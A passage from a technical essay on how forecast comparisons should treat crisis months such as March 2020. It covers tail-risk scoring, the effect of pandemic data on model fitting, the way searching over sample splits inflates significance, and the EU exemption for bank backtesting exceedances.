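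The gap between the two shares is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Coelho resampled whole calendar years because the windows for different indices cover the same crises, and the 95% interval for the gap was 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. With bootstrap thresholds, the shares were closer, at 12.9% and 9.5%.

Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, finds the same tendency in simulations where the true model is known. The simulated returns had heavy tails and changing volatility, and the test compared the true model with one that wrongly assumed normal shocks, at the 1% level. With one year of daily data, the test significantly favoured the true model in 0.5% of samples and the wrong one in 10.1%. With ten years, the figures were 8.6% and 0.8%, so the test rarely favoured the wrong model but still failed to detect the true model's advantage in about nine in ten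 samples. Bauer concludes that such comparisons need windows of several years, and notes that the relationships under study may change in that time.

A better test cannot remove the shortage altogether. Coelho derives a minimum number of exceedances that any test needs for some pairs of forecasts. This minimum depends on how far apart the forecasts are relative to their difference in expected score, and it does not shrink as the level becomes more extreme. Coelho's method, which remains valid however often the analyst checks the results, typically needed between 126 and 237 misses to separate a correct interval from one that was too narrow or too wide. A test planned for a fixed sample, with the variance known, would need roughly half as many, which would still take a decade or more at six misses a year.

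### After the crisis has been removed

Deleting the crisis from a comparison of risk forecasts removes the informative observations. In the tick-loss example, dropping every month with an exceedance leaves A ahead by the same 0.049 points each month. Because the difference never varies, the result is infinitely significant, but the analyst could have calculated it before the test began.

The log score shows the same effect, but less starkly. Suppose a fall of 17% comes once in 50 months, which makes B better than A in the long run. A test of 250 months with five such crashes and otherwise average results gives a statistic of −0.58, which slightly favours B but is far from significant. If the crashes are left out, the statistic is 2.65, and A appears significantly better even though it is the worse model.

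The second result is valid, but only for comparing the models in months without a crash. Removing the crisis makes the statistic more stable because it leaves out most of the uncertainty about the long-run average. A small p-value from such a sample is therefore no evidence that the model will be better when crises are included.

This objection applies less to Iacone and colleagues' advice, because they compare point forecasts of GDP. A point forecast has no width, so neither forecaster is sure to score slightly better by ignoring rare events. Excluding two or three quarters can then reveal a difference in ordinary accuracy that the pandemic had hidden. For predictive densities and risk limits, the same exclusion favours the forecast that makes less allowance for rare events.

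### When the crisis month's score is itself an estimate

In many Bayesian comparisons, the crisis month's log score is the logarithm of a simulated density $\hat p$. The density is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low. For the size of this bias, Gustafsson and Villani use the approximation

$$\mathbb E[\ln\hat p]-\ln p\approx-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2},$$

where $p$ is the true density. It follows from expanding the logarithm around $p$ to the second order. The variance of $\ln\hat p$ is about $\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)/p^2$, so the bias is minus half of it. If repeated runs on the same data give log scores with a standard deviation of 1 nat, they are also about half a nat too low on average.

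For a normal model with a known variance and an unknown mean, the bias has an explicit form:

$$-\frac1{2M}\left[\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{1+2c}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,D^2}{(1+c)(1+2c)}\right)-1\right].$$

Here $D$ is the distance of the outcome from the estimated mean in standard deviations, $c$ is the uncertainty about the mean relative to the variance of the data (roughly one divided by the number of past observations), and $M$ is the number of independent draws. With 1,000 draws and 20 past observations, the bias is 0.001 nats at five standard deviations, 0.04 at ten and about 0.25 at twelve, where the approximation is becoming rough. Because the exponential depends on the square of the distance, more draws reduce the bias only slowly when the outlier is severe. The bias is larger for models with many variables.

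The bias is usually larger for a thin-tailed model than for a heavy-tailed one, so simulation can exaggerate a lead that the crisis had already made large.

Gustafsson and Villani's remedy avoids averaging densities in the tail. The total log score over the test period equals the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data:

$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})=\ln p(y_{1:T})-\ln p(y_{1:t_0}).$$

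One way to estimate each term, due to Siddhartha Chib, rearranges Bayes' theorem:

$$p(y_{1:T})=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid y_{1:T})}.$$

The identity holds for any parameter value $\theta$, so the analyst picks one near the centre of the posterior distribution. The outlier enters the numerator, which needs no simulation. Only the denominator has to be simulated, and draws are plentiful near the chosen value.

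In a model of the US economy with Student-t errors, the remedy cut the standard deviation of the total score across 50 runs from 0.54 nats to 0.14, and the computing time from 27 seconds to 2.5. Bridge sampling, a second way of estimating marginal likelihoods, cut the standard deviation to 0.09 nats but took almost eight minutes. For a single ordinary quarter, the usual method was more precise, because the remedy subtracts two estimates that each contain some error.

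In their other example, the estimates can be compared with an exact answer. A model predicts winning times in 35 Scottish hill races from distance and climb, leaving out one race at a time, and is scored under two different priors. One race, Knock Hill, is a severe outlier. With the usual treatment of outliers, the estimated scores under the two priors overlapped across 400 runs, so which one ranked first could depend on the random seed. With the marginal-likelihood method, the two sets of scores were clearly separate.

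The remedy depends on accurate marginal likelihoods, which are hard to compute for very large models. It also establishes only the score during the crisis, and even an exact score for the third quarter of 1980 is a single observation.

### What would settle the ranking

Data from more crashes would show which model is better, but collecting enough can take a long time. One crash in a five-year test is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between once in 11 months and once in about 2,400 months. Model B is better if crashes come more often than once in 71 months, which is well inside that range. If the true rate were half that, once in 142 months, it would take about eight crashes, or 95 years of data, before the 95% interval excluded once in 71 months. This calculation assumes that every crash is a fall of 17% and that A's lead in ordinary months is known exactly.

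A panel of countries or assets adds crises to the sample faster if the crises happen at different times. Local banking crises and failed harvests may meet this condition, but March 2020 does not, because it hit nearly every country and asset at once. If the score differences of 20 countries have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is about as informative as an average over 1.2 independent countries. Coelho's seven indices produced 2,130 comparisons of 250-day windows at each level, but the interval for the main result was still 18 percentage points wide.

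The remaining option is to state an assumption about the tails. Coelho proves that without one, no valid test can show that the forecast with the less cautious expected shortfall is better, however good its record. The proof adds a tiny probability of an enormous loss to the distribution of returns. If that probability is one in a million each month, a five-year sample will almost certainly look the same as before, yet a large enough loss reverses the ranking. A test can show that the more cautious forecast is better without such an assumption, because even larger losses could only strengthen the case against the less cautious one. Coelho therefore recommends that anyone using these tests to reward a less cautious forecast state the largest loss they consider possible.

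For A and B, the assumption can be stated as a limit on the standard deviation of returns. Their difference in log score depends only on the squared return, so A is better if the long-run standard deviation, crashes included, is below 4.45%. A Student-t distribution with a standard deviation of 4% meets this condition. The fact that an investment cannot lose more than 100% does not guarantee it, because B would gain 112 nats on A in a month of total loss, and one such month in 217 years would make B the better model.

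## Whether the crisis month helps to forecast later ones

Even if we know exactly which model forecast best in the last crisis, that helps us choose a model only if the same one is likely to forecast best in the next. People who count March 2020 in full assume that it helps predict how models will perform in later crises, while those who leave it out assume that it helps little. Much of the evidence both sides cite is about whether to use the month when estimating a model's coefficients, which is a different question.

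### Fitting and scoring

A researcher can decide separately whether to fit models on a crisis month and whether to count forecasts of that month in the scores.

Suppose that a monthly growth rate has a variance of 1 and that its expected value is half the previous month's value. From 100 ordinary months, a researcher estimates this coefficient by least squares and gets 0.5. Growth is then zero for a month, −20 in the next and +10 in the one after. With the fall and the rebound in the data, the estimate becomes

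$$\frac{\sum y_{t-1}y_t}{\sum y_{t-1}^2}=\frac{50-200}{100+400}=-0.3 .$$

Using a coefficient of −0.3 instead of 0.5 raises the expected squared error in an ordinary month from 0.75 to 1.39. If the researcher drops the two extreme months only from the scores, the distorted coefficient still worsens later forecasts until enough new data correct it. If the researcher drops them only from the fitting data, the coefficient stays at 0.5, but the forecast for the rebound month is −10. The resulting squared error of 400 contributes as much to the average as more than 500 ordinary months combined.

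That forecast of −10 shows a third way a crisis month matters. Even a model fitted without the crisis month uses that month's value as the latest observation when forecasting the next month. To prevent this, the researcher has to treat the value as missing and replace it with an estimate.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) treats leaving months out of the scores and leaving them out of the fitting data as the same decision. It compares pretrained models with econometric ones from 2020 to 2022 and leaves March to June 2020 out of the scores. It gives simplicity as the reason and cites work by Schorfheide and Song as evidence that such approaches can work well. But Schorfheide and Song left pandemic months out of the fitting data, so their results can't show whether to score forecasts of those months. In the months that were scored, the econometric models sometimes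 made large errors, mainly in the second half of 2020. The excluded months may have caused some of these errors, either by changing the estimated coefficients or by serving as recent observations in later forecasts.

### Estimating models on pandemic data

US payroll employment fell by about 15% between March and April 2020, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. When researchers fitted standard vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several series from the past values of all of them, to data that included such extreme months, the forecasts were often implausible. Marcellino, Clark and colleagues (2021) report in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* that the forecasts for some variables became explosive.

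Schorfheide and Song estimated their VAR without the first pandemic months. Lenza and Primiceri kept the months but assigned them a larger error variance, which reduces their influence on the coefficients. *Bayesian VARs of the U.S. economy before and during the pandemic* describes their model, which covers US unemployment, employment and four price indices. Lenza and Primiceri accept that dropping the months may be good enough for estimating coefficients, but they warn that it understates the uncertainty of forecasts.

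Marcellino and colleagues explain the effect of a larger variance with a one-variable model like the one above. After a new month, the updated coefficient is a weighted average of the old estimate and the ratio $y_t/y_{t-1}$, and the weight on the new ratio is

$$\kappa=\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\sigma_t^2/y_{t-1}^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the old estimate and $\sigma_t^2$ is the error variance in that month. In the example, the old estimate is 0.5 with a variance of 0.0075, and the rebound gives a ratio of −0.5. With the ordinary error variance of 0.75, $\kappa$ is 0.8 and the coefficient falls to −0.3, as before. If the model instead allows an error with a standard deviation of 20 in that month, $\kappa$ is 0.007 and the coefficient stays at 0.49. For the coefficient, then, a large enough variance has almost the same effect as dropping the month.

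The two approaches differ in how wide they make later forecasts. If the researcher drops both extreme months, the estimated standard deviation of the errors stays at 0.87, as if such months could not happen. Keeping them in a model with a single constant variance raises the estimate to about 2.9, even if the coefficient stays at 0.5. Forecasts for ordinary months are then more than three times as wide as they should be.

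Models with stochastic volatility let the variance change, but the changes are usually modeled as persistent, so one extreme month widens the forecast intervals for a long time afterwards. Marcellino and colleagues add an outlier term, which multiplies the standard deviation of a single month's error. It is usually 1 and occasionally much larger. They compare this model with four others that also have stochastic volatility: one without the outlier term, one with Student-t errors, one with a separate indicator variable for every month from March 2020, and one that treats extreme values as missing.

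During 2020, these models gave reasonable point forecasts, but the widths of their forecast densities differed greatly. The model without an outlier term gave extremely wide densities. The indicator variables absorbed the whole surprise in each pandemic month, so the estimated uncertainty stayed at its pre-pandemic level. Treating the extreme observations as missing gave somewhat wider densities than the indicator variables did, but they were still "strikingly tight". Marcellino and colleagues prefer the intermediate widths that the outlier term gave, though they call this a subjective assessment.

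They scored forecasts of 16 monthly US series from 1985 to 2017. The outlier model and the Student-t model had similar, marginal advantages over the model without an outlier term, and all three beat a VAR with constant volatility. Allowing for outliers therefore did not make forecasts less accurate in this test, which ended before the pandemic. Bobeica and Hartwig also use Student-t errors, in models of euro area inflation.

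Corradin, Billio and Casarin (2022), in *Forecasting Economic Indicators with Robust Factor Models*, also object to dropping outliers because it discards information. They fit factor models to 44 US and European series from December 2001 to January 2021 and compare two alternatives. One gives each month a weight of

$$\frac{\varepsilon_0^2}{\varepsilon_0^2+\varepsilon_t^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ measures how badly the factors fit that month and $\varepsilon_0$ is a reference size. A month with a misfit ten times the reference size keeps about 1% of its weight. The other method sets the weight of outliers to exactly zero, so it is closer to dropping them than to keeping their information.

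These studies support keeping crisis months in the fitting data, provided the model can treat them as unusual. They don't establish how to score forecasts for those months, but they show a danger in excluding the months from both fitting and scoring. A model fitted without crises produces forecast densities that are too narrow, and a test without crises can't detect this.

### Updated and frozen coefficients

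Siliverstovs tested the fitting decision directly with the factor model of euro area GDP described earlier. One version re-estimated its coefficients every quarter, while the other kept those estimated for the fourth quarter of 2019. Both used the latest monthly indicators. The table gives quarterly growth in percent.

| Quarter of 2020 | Updated coefficients | Frozen coefficients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
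| First | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.7 |
| Second | −4.8 | −3.7 | −11.8 |
| Third | 5.1 | 2.7 | 12.7 |

Updating the coefficients lowered the total squared error over the second and third quarters by about 36%. Industrial production, orders and exports had all moved sharply together, which made their common factor easier to estimate. The estimated effect of the factor on GDP rose from 0.15 to 0.53, and the factor's month-to-month persistence fell from 0.82 to 0.16.

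The same data made the autoregression's forecast for the third quarter much less accurate. The autoregression used only past GDP, which had just collapsed, while the factor model also used monthly data from the recovery. Whether extreme months help or harm the fit therefore depends on the model. A general rule to freeze coefficients, as the New York Fed did for its own forecasts, would have made this factor model worse.

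However, the test covers only two quarters of a single crisis. For the second quarter, the updated version was trained on data that included monthly figures for that same quarter. The test shows that pandemic data helped to forecast the rest of the pandemic, but not that they will help in the next crisis.

In *Have Standard VARs Remained Stable Since the Crisis?*, Aastveit, Carriero and colleagues (2016) looked for changes in the coefficients of US VARs using several methods, all of which suggested a break around 2008. Unemployment in particular behaved differently afterward. They then compared ways to forecast after such a break, including coefficients that drift over time, a 20-year rolling window, and an average of forecasts from windows of 8 to 30 years. None was clearly best. Drifting coefficients did best in a model with four variables, while averaging over windows gave the most consistent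 gains in a model with 13.

Aastveit and colleagues also cite the opposite finding by Stock and Watson, who attributed the 2007–2009 recession to unusually large shocks and found no change in how the economy responded to them. The disagreement affects how to interpret forecast scores as well as how to fit models. If only the shocks were larger, the crisis months are an unusually informative test of relationships that still hold. If the relationships changed, scores from before 2008 measure how well a model described the old ones, in calm months as much as in the crisis.

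### Rankings in 2008–2009 and 2020–2021

*Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* reports results for both crises. It forecasts 20 US series one quarter ahead with models in which three common factors drive all the series. The factors persist from one quarter to the next in the dynamic version but not in the static one. The benchmark is a large VAR with stochastic volatility. The table shows the percentage by which each version's squared error was lower than the benchmark's, so a negative number means the benchmark did better. Calm quarters are all those since 2000 outside the two crises.

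| Series | Dynamic: calm | Dynamic: 2008–09 | Dynamic: 2020–21 | Static: calm | Static: 2008–09 | Static: 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's policy rate | −32 | 57 | 46 | −48 | 49 | 58 |
| Five-year rate minus policy rate | 12 | 76 | 69 | 7 | 63 | 75 |
| GDP | 7 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −122 | 6 |
| Industrial production | −23 | −6 | −25 | −61 | −88 | 7 |
| Housing starts | 6 | 36 | −32 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
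| S&P 500 | 12 | 14 | −48 | 15 | 12 | −24 |

The policy rate forecasts give the strongest argument for including the earlier crisis. Both factor models were less accurate than the benchmark in calm quarters but much more accurate in the two crises, when the Federal Reserve cut rates quickly. Someone who chose a model using only the calm quarters would have picked the benchmark, whose squared error in 2020–2021 was about twice that of either factor model.

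For the S&P 500, the dynamic model's performance in the 2008–2009 crisis was a misleading guide to its performance in the pandemic. The model beat the benchmark in calm quarters and by slightly more in 2008–2009, but in the pandemic its squared error was 48% larger than the benchmark's.

Across all 20 series, the 2008–2009 results were a poor guide to the pandemic results. Guessing would correctly predict whether a model beat the benchmark in the pandemic for about 10 series. The dynamic model either beat the benchmark in both crises or lost to it in both for 12 series, and the static model did so for 10. Results from the calm quarters were no better a guide, agreeing with the pandemic results for 8 series with the dynamic model and 11 with the static one. The calm results also include quarters after 2021, which nobody choosing a model in 2019 could have used.

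Of the two factor models, the dynamic version had the smaller squared error for 15 of the 20 series in calm quarters and for 19 in 2008–2009, but for only 4 in 2020–2021. A researcher choosing between them in 2019 would have picked the dynamic version whether or not the scores included the financial crisis, and it would then have had the larger error for most series in the pandemic.

This is probably because the financial crisis brought several bad quarters in a row, which suits a model with persistent factors, while in 2020 the economy collapsed and rebounded within months. Liu and Vasnev's correction to unemployment forecasts, which also relies on persistence, showed the same reversal. But the 20 series move together, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests would.

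Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, compared 20 models on 12 monthly UK series from 2008 to autumn 2020. In the four series whose one-month-ahead forecasts they examined closely, the best model of 2008–2019 was never the best in 2020. With 20 models, some nearly tied, the leader would often change by chance, so the size of the earlier winners' errors in 2020 is more informative. The earlier winner for employment, a linear model with many predictors, forecast a collapse that never came. Hours worked did collapse, but the earlier winner for that series, a neural network, barely responded to the shock.

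One reason is that some weaknesses have no effect in calm periods. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, forecasts an average of past outcomes, so its forecasts can never go beyond the range of outcomes in its fitting data. This limit doesn't matter until an outcome leaves that range, as hours worked did in 2020. A variant with a small linear model inside each tree has no such limit, an advantage that no test on calm months could have revealed. For hours worked, the variant's four versions had squared errors 22% to 31% below those of a simple autoregression, while the errors of the other nonlinear models were 5% to 50% above.

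But fitting models on an earlier crisis also made some forecasts worse. The only recession in the fitting data was the one in 2008–2009, when economic activity and housing prices fell together. Most machine-learning models therefore forecast a similar fall in the housing part of the retail price index in 2020, but that part dropped only slightly. The linear models with many predictors had squared errors more than ten times those of the autoregression. An economist could have recognised that the link between activity and housing prices was specific to 2008, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that the models' data did not contain this information.

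*Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024) found a similar contrast in forecasts of China's GDP. Machine-learning models were nearly as accurate in 2008–2010 as in the milder Asian crisis of 1997–1998. They did worse in 2020–2022, particularly at turning points, even though they were trained on more variables. City lockdowns affected the economy in a completely different way from the fall in export demand after 2008, according to the paper.

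### Borrowing errors from an earlier crisis

Some forecasters deliberately give an earlier crisis extra weight. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic forecast US GDP from data available at the end of April 2020 in *Forecasting the COVID-19 Recession and Recovery*, published that July. Most of their models that used industrial production forecast first-quarter growth at an annual rate of about −1.5%, while the first official figure was −4.8%. They then adjusted each model's new forecasts by adding, horizon by horizon, the errors it had made from the third quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2011.

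For the first quarter of 2020, this correction brought the estimates much closer to the official figure when the predictor was the credit spread or stock-market volatility. It made no difference with industrial production or employment. For later quarters, the corrected forecasts based on those two indicators implied that GDP might still be below its pre-pandemic level at the end of 2022. Almost all the uncorrected forecasts based on industrial production showed GDP recovering during 2021, and it passed its pre-pandemic level in the first half of that year. Using the errors of 2008 therefore helped to forecast the fall in GDP but made forecasts of the recovery too pessimistic. Foroni and colleagues could not have checked this in advance because they knew of no comparable crisis before 2008 on which to test the method.

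*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) applies the same method to the inflation surge of 2021, with much better results. The basic model forecasts monthly US inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error. Fitted on data from 1960 to 2020, it forecast about 3.5% for 2021, but inflation averaged 6.93%. Adding the errors that the model would have made from February 1978 to January 1979 raised the forecast to 6.83%. Refitting the model only on data from 1973–1980 also closed most of the gap between forecast and actual inflation.

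Stevanović blames the mix of months in the fitting data. If $T_N$ of the $T$ months are normal, $T_C$ come from periods of supply shocks, and the model's constant term is $\alpha_N$ in the first group and $\alpha_C$ in the second, the estimate from all the data is close to

$$\frac{T_N}{T}\,\alpha_N+\frac{T_C}{T}\,\alpha_C .$$

The years 1973–1980 make up only 13% of the months from 1960 to 2020, so they have little effect on the estimate. If this explanation is right, the relevant crisis months get too little weight when a similar shock arrives, even if every crisis month is kept in the fitting data.

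The result depends on choosing the right episode, and hindsight may have helped with that choice. The forecasts start from December 2020, but Stevanović chose the 1978–1979 window because it resembled early 2021. One of the warning signs cited for December 2020 is an index of supply-chain pressure that the New York Fed first published in January 2022. Stevanović reports using the 1970s comparison to make unusually high forecasts in May 2021, but prices were already rising fast by then. A variant that gives more weight to past months when oil-price growth was similar to December 2020 produces similar results without a chosen window, but it still depends on the choice of oil prices. The figures of 6.83% and 6.93% are averages over the year, so monthly errors can cancel out.

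### How much of the last crisis to expect in the next

For scoring, these findings suggest asking what share of a model's lead in the last crisis it would keep in the next. Call this share $r$. With $q$ again for the share of future months that will be crises, the expected score difference becomes

$$(1-q)\,\mu_{\text{ord}}+q\,r\,d_{\text{crisis}} .$$

Counting the crisis month in full assumes that $r$ is 1, while leaving it out treats $r$ as 0, even if the analyst expects more crises. If the ranking reverses from one crisis to the next, as it did for the two factor models, $r$ is negative and counting the month is worse than ignoring it.

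Even a small positive $r$ can justify counting some of a large difference. In the dispersion test, if $r$ is 1, the three-regime model is a better choice than plain HAR when months like March 2020 come more often than once in about 1,100 months. If $r$ is 0.1, such months would have to come more often than once in about 112 months, or nine years.

The value of $r$ may well be higher for the width of a forecast than for its centre, because a density can allow for a large shock whatever its cause, while a point forecast has to get the direction and duration right. The earlier evidence is mixed. Flexible shock distributions helped in both crises, but Student-t shocks added almost nothing to the dispersion forecasts outside March 2020. Two crises are too few to estimate $r$ for either kind of forecast.

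### Choosing before one crisis and scoring in the next

To test this directly, a researcher could take a set of models as they stood at the end of 2019 and rank them twice on their scores up to then, once with the financial crisis counted and once without it. The researcher would then score both winners from March 2020. If the winner chosen with the financial crisis counted did better, counting it was useful. The researcher would have to fix the dates of both crises beforehand and use the same fitted models in both rankings, so that the rankings differed only in whether the financial crisis counted. Repeating the test with models fitted without the financial crisis would show the effect of including it in the fitting data.

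Researchers could run much of this test without making new forecasts, because the monthly scores from Ataei and colleagues' dispersion test already cover both crises. Other countries and earlier pairs of crises, such as the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, would add cases.

The test can't distinguish the two rankings when both pick the same model, as they probably would have for the two factor models. A researcher would also need about 190 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that picks the better model 60% of the time from one that does so half the time, and choices for series hit by the same crisis are not independent.

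## Who decides that a month does not count, and when

A researcher usually knows what happened in March 2020, and often how each model scored, before deciding whether the month should count. The researcher may sincerely believe the usual reasons for leaving it out: the data were wrong, the cause lay outside the models, all the models failed, or the event will not recur. But a researcher can also pick whichever reason produces the preferred ranking, and readers can't tell from the published result which of these happened.

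### What a free choice is worth

Suppose two models are equally good and the test includes one crisis month with errors large enough to decide the overall ranking. Each model has an even chance of doing better in the ordinary months and, independently, an even chance of doing better in the crisis. If the researcher decides beforehand whether to count the crisis month, the researcher's preferred model comes first half the time. If the researcher sees the rankings with and without that month and reports the more convenient one, the preferred model comes first three times out of four, because it misses first place only when it trails in both rankings.

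This choice does little to produce statistically significant results, since a month that dominates the test keeps the Diebold–Mariano statistic close to 1 or −1. Freedom to drop less extreme months is more likely to produce them. If two models are equally good and their score differences over 120 months are independent and normally distributed, the researcher's preferred model should come out significantly better in 2.5% of two-sided 5% tests. If the researcher always drops the month that hurts that model most, the rate rises to about 5%. Dropping the three worst months raises it to about 11%. Those three differences add up to about 6.8 monthly standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 120-month total is about 11 monthly standard deviations, so removing them adds roughly 0.6 to the statistic. The remaining months also vary less, which adds a little more.

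### Searching over start dates

Every researcher has to choose when the test begins, and that choice can exclude bad months without anyone openly dropping them. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, examine what happens when the choice depends on the results. They found no accepted guidelines for where to split the data. Some studies use the first 20 years to fit the models and test on the rest, while others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for the test. One study of stock returns from 1947 to 2005 reported tests starting in 1965, 1976 and 2000.

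With an expanding window, each forecast uses all the earlier data, so moving the test's start date changes which months count but not the forecasts. Choosing a late start is therefore a way to exclude months, though only a block at the beginning.

Hansen and Timmermann compare a benchmark with a larger model that contains the same predictors and some extra ones. The null hypothesis is that the extra predictors are useless. Let $\rho$ be the share of the $n$ months used for the first fit, $e_{0,t}$ the benchmark's error and $e_{1,t}$ the larger model's. The test statistic is

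$$T(\rho)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}\sum_{t>\rho n}\big(e_{0,t}^2-e_{1,t}^2\big),$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the errors. With one extra predictor and a constant error variance, they prove that under the null hypothesis the statistic behaves in long samples like

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\big(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\big)+\ln\rho,$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The first term averages zero and the second is negative, so a larger model with a useless predictor should do slightly worse than the benchmark. It pays for estimating a coefficient that it doesn't need.

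The threshold for significance allows for the accuracy a larger model loses by estimating extra coefficients. With two extra predictors, the 5% threshold is 1.87 if half the data go into the first fit, but −0.24 if only a tenth do. In the second case, the extra predictors can be significant even though the larger model forecast less accurately than the benchmark. A significant result means that the predictors contain some information, but it doesn't by itself justify switching to the larger model.

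If a researcher fixes the start date beforehand, a 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. Hansen and Timmermann simulated a researcher who tries every start date between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and reports the most favourable result.

| Intended error rate | After the search, one extra predictor | After the search, five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
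| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

Late start dates cause many of the false rejections. When the researcher searched only start dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample, the 5% test still rejected more than 10% of the time. Early start dates leave a longer test, which makes it easier to detect a predictor that really works. A significant result that appears only in a short, recent test is therefore suspect for both reasons.

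In an application to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010, the start dates ran from July 1934 to May 2002. The statistic ranged from −6.77 to 2.01, so the start date affected even which forecast had the lower squared error. Hansen and Timmermann note that occasional extreme returns visibly moved the statistic.

These error rates don't apply directly to removing March 2020 from the middle of a test, but they show that a choice that is hard to notice can triple the error rate. This can happen without dishonesty. As Hansen and Timmermann point out, each researcher may try only one date while the profession tries many, and the dates that gave interesting results influence the next researcher's choice. The convention of ending samples in 2019 limits each researcher's freedom, but researchers adopted it after seeing how 2020 affected their models.

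### Tests that allow for the search

One remedy is to let the researcher search across start dates but make the test stricter. Hansen and Timmermann compare the smallest p-value from all the start dates with the distribution that such a minimum would have under the null hypothesis. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

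Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, independently developed a similar method for choosing the number of observations used to fit the models, which ranged from 93 to 216 in well-known studies of monthly exchange rates. They calculate the usual test statistic for every window size between 15% and 85% of the sample, then compare either the largest or the average absolute value with thresholds designed for that purpose. The largest value represents a researcher who reports only the best result, while the average suits one who has no idea which window is best. They also fix the range of windows so that a researcher can't search over different ranges.

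Rossi and Inoue are also concerned that a researcher who honestly picks one arbitrary window may miss a model that forecasts well only with other windows. In their application, the evidence that economic models improve exchange-rate forecasts became much stronger when they considered many windows, even with the stricter thresholds.

A single standard split would prevent the search, but no split suits every purpose. *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods* (2024) finds that conclusions about machine-learning forecasts of exchange rates can depend on the split. For accurate confidence intervals, it recommends a test period a quarter as long as the fitting period. For its own test of whether exchange rates are predictable, it recommends periods of equal length, because a longer test period makes predictability easier to detect.

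The same correction could cover the treatment of a crisis month. A researcher who plans to report the result with the month, without it and with a capped score could test each version at 1.67% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false positive would then be at most 5%, provided each test is valid on its own. The correction covers only the planned versions. It also doesn't resolve the disagreement about crises, because the three versions measure different things. Rossi and Inoue's method for comparing separate models assumes that the data are stationary under the null hypothesis, which rules out lasting breaks. Someone who leaves out March 2020 because the economy worked differently that month would reject that assumption.

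### The EU's exemption for banks' risk models

Banking regulators faced this problem in 2020. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each bank checks its loss daily against a limit that, according to its model, the loss has a 1% chance of exceeding. In 250 trading days, a correct model should have two or three exceedances, which EU law calls overshootings. Under that law, a multiplier in the capital formula starts at 3, rises from the fifth exceedance onwards, and reaches 4 at the tenth.

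In June 2020, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* added Article 500c to the capital rules. In exceptional circumstances, the article lets a supervisor decide case by case whether a bank may leave exceedances out of this calculation. The exceedances must have occurred between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2021 and must not result from deficiencies in the model. The article therefore covered the turmoil of March 2020, which had already happened, and the 18 months still to come.

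Suppose a bank had three exceedances on ordinary days and nine in March. With all twelve counted, the multiplier is 4. If the supervisor disregards the nine in March, the multiplier falls to 3, and the capital requirement it applies to falls by a quarter.

The exemption depends mainly on the condition about deficiencies, which is hard to apply. If a model's 1% limits are correct every day, the chance of ten or more exceedances in 250 days is about 0.03%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for twelve, and the model must have understated the risk. Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, had proposed an exemption in *10 Amendments of Markus FERBER related to 2020/0066(COD)*, explaining that the multiplier can rise when volatility exceeds what a bank's model predicted. But the model is supposed to predict volatility, so the exemption makes sense only if a deficiency means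 something narrower, such as falling short of what a competent model could have done with the information available. A supervisor could look for this by comparing banks with similar portfolios. If one bank had twelve exceedances and its peers had five, the pandemic would not explain the difference.

Also, the exemption can only lower a bank's count, because it removes exceedances but keeps the days without them. An analyst who drops March 2020 from a forecast comparison at least drops every model's successes that month along with its failures.

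The European Parliament and Council's reason was that the backtesting requirement is highly procyclical, meaning that it makes banks hold more capital just when markets are falling and they most need to keep lending. That is a good argument for suspending the penalty, but it has little to do with how well the models had forecast. A law could have relieved the banks by freezing the multiplier while still counting the exceedances, which would have left the evidence about their models unchanged.

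The same regulation required more disclosure for other kinds of relief. Banks could temporarily leave their central bank reserves out of the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures, but they then had to publish the ratio they would have had without the exclusion. Similar duties applied to relief for expected credit losses and for unrealised losses on government debt. Article 500c does not require a bank to disclose how many exceedances its supervisor disregarded. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on supervisory reporting and disclosure requirements* (2020), banks fill in the market-risk form after applying the exemption, while the leverage ratio gets a separate row for the figure without relief. Outsiders may still be able to count the exceedances, because other EU rules make banks with internal models publish a comparison of their daily limits with their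 trading results.

### From one pandemic to a standing rule

The amended law, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, also required the European Commission to report by the end of 2021 on whether supervisors should have this power in future crises. A standing rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/789* (2025), now sets out how the European Banking Authority is to decide whether extraordinary circumstances have occurred. Under newer capital rules, such a finding allows supervisors to relax some requirements for banks' models.

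The EBA has to find that there was significant stress in financial markets across borders, or a major change of regime, and that this is likely to make the test results unrepresentative of how adequate the models are. It looks at volatility, sudden changes in correlations and how quickly the stress appeared. It also considers whether volatility, or its relative change, was comparable to that in the global financial crisis or the pandemic. For backtesting, it compares market behaviour during the stress with market behaviour in the period that banks used to calibrate their limits.

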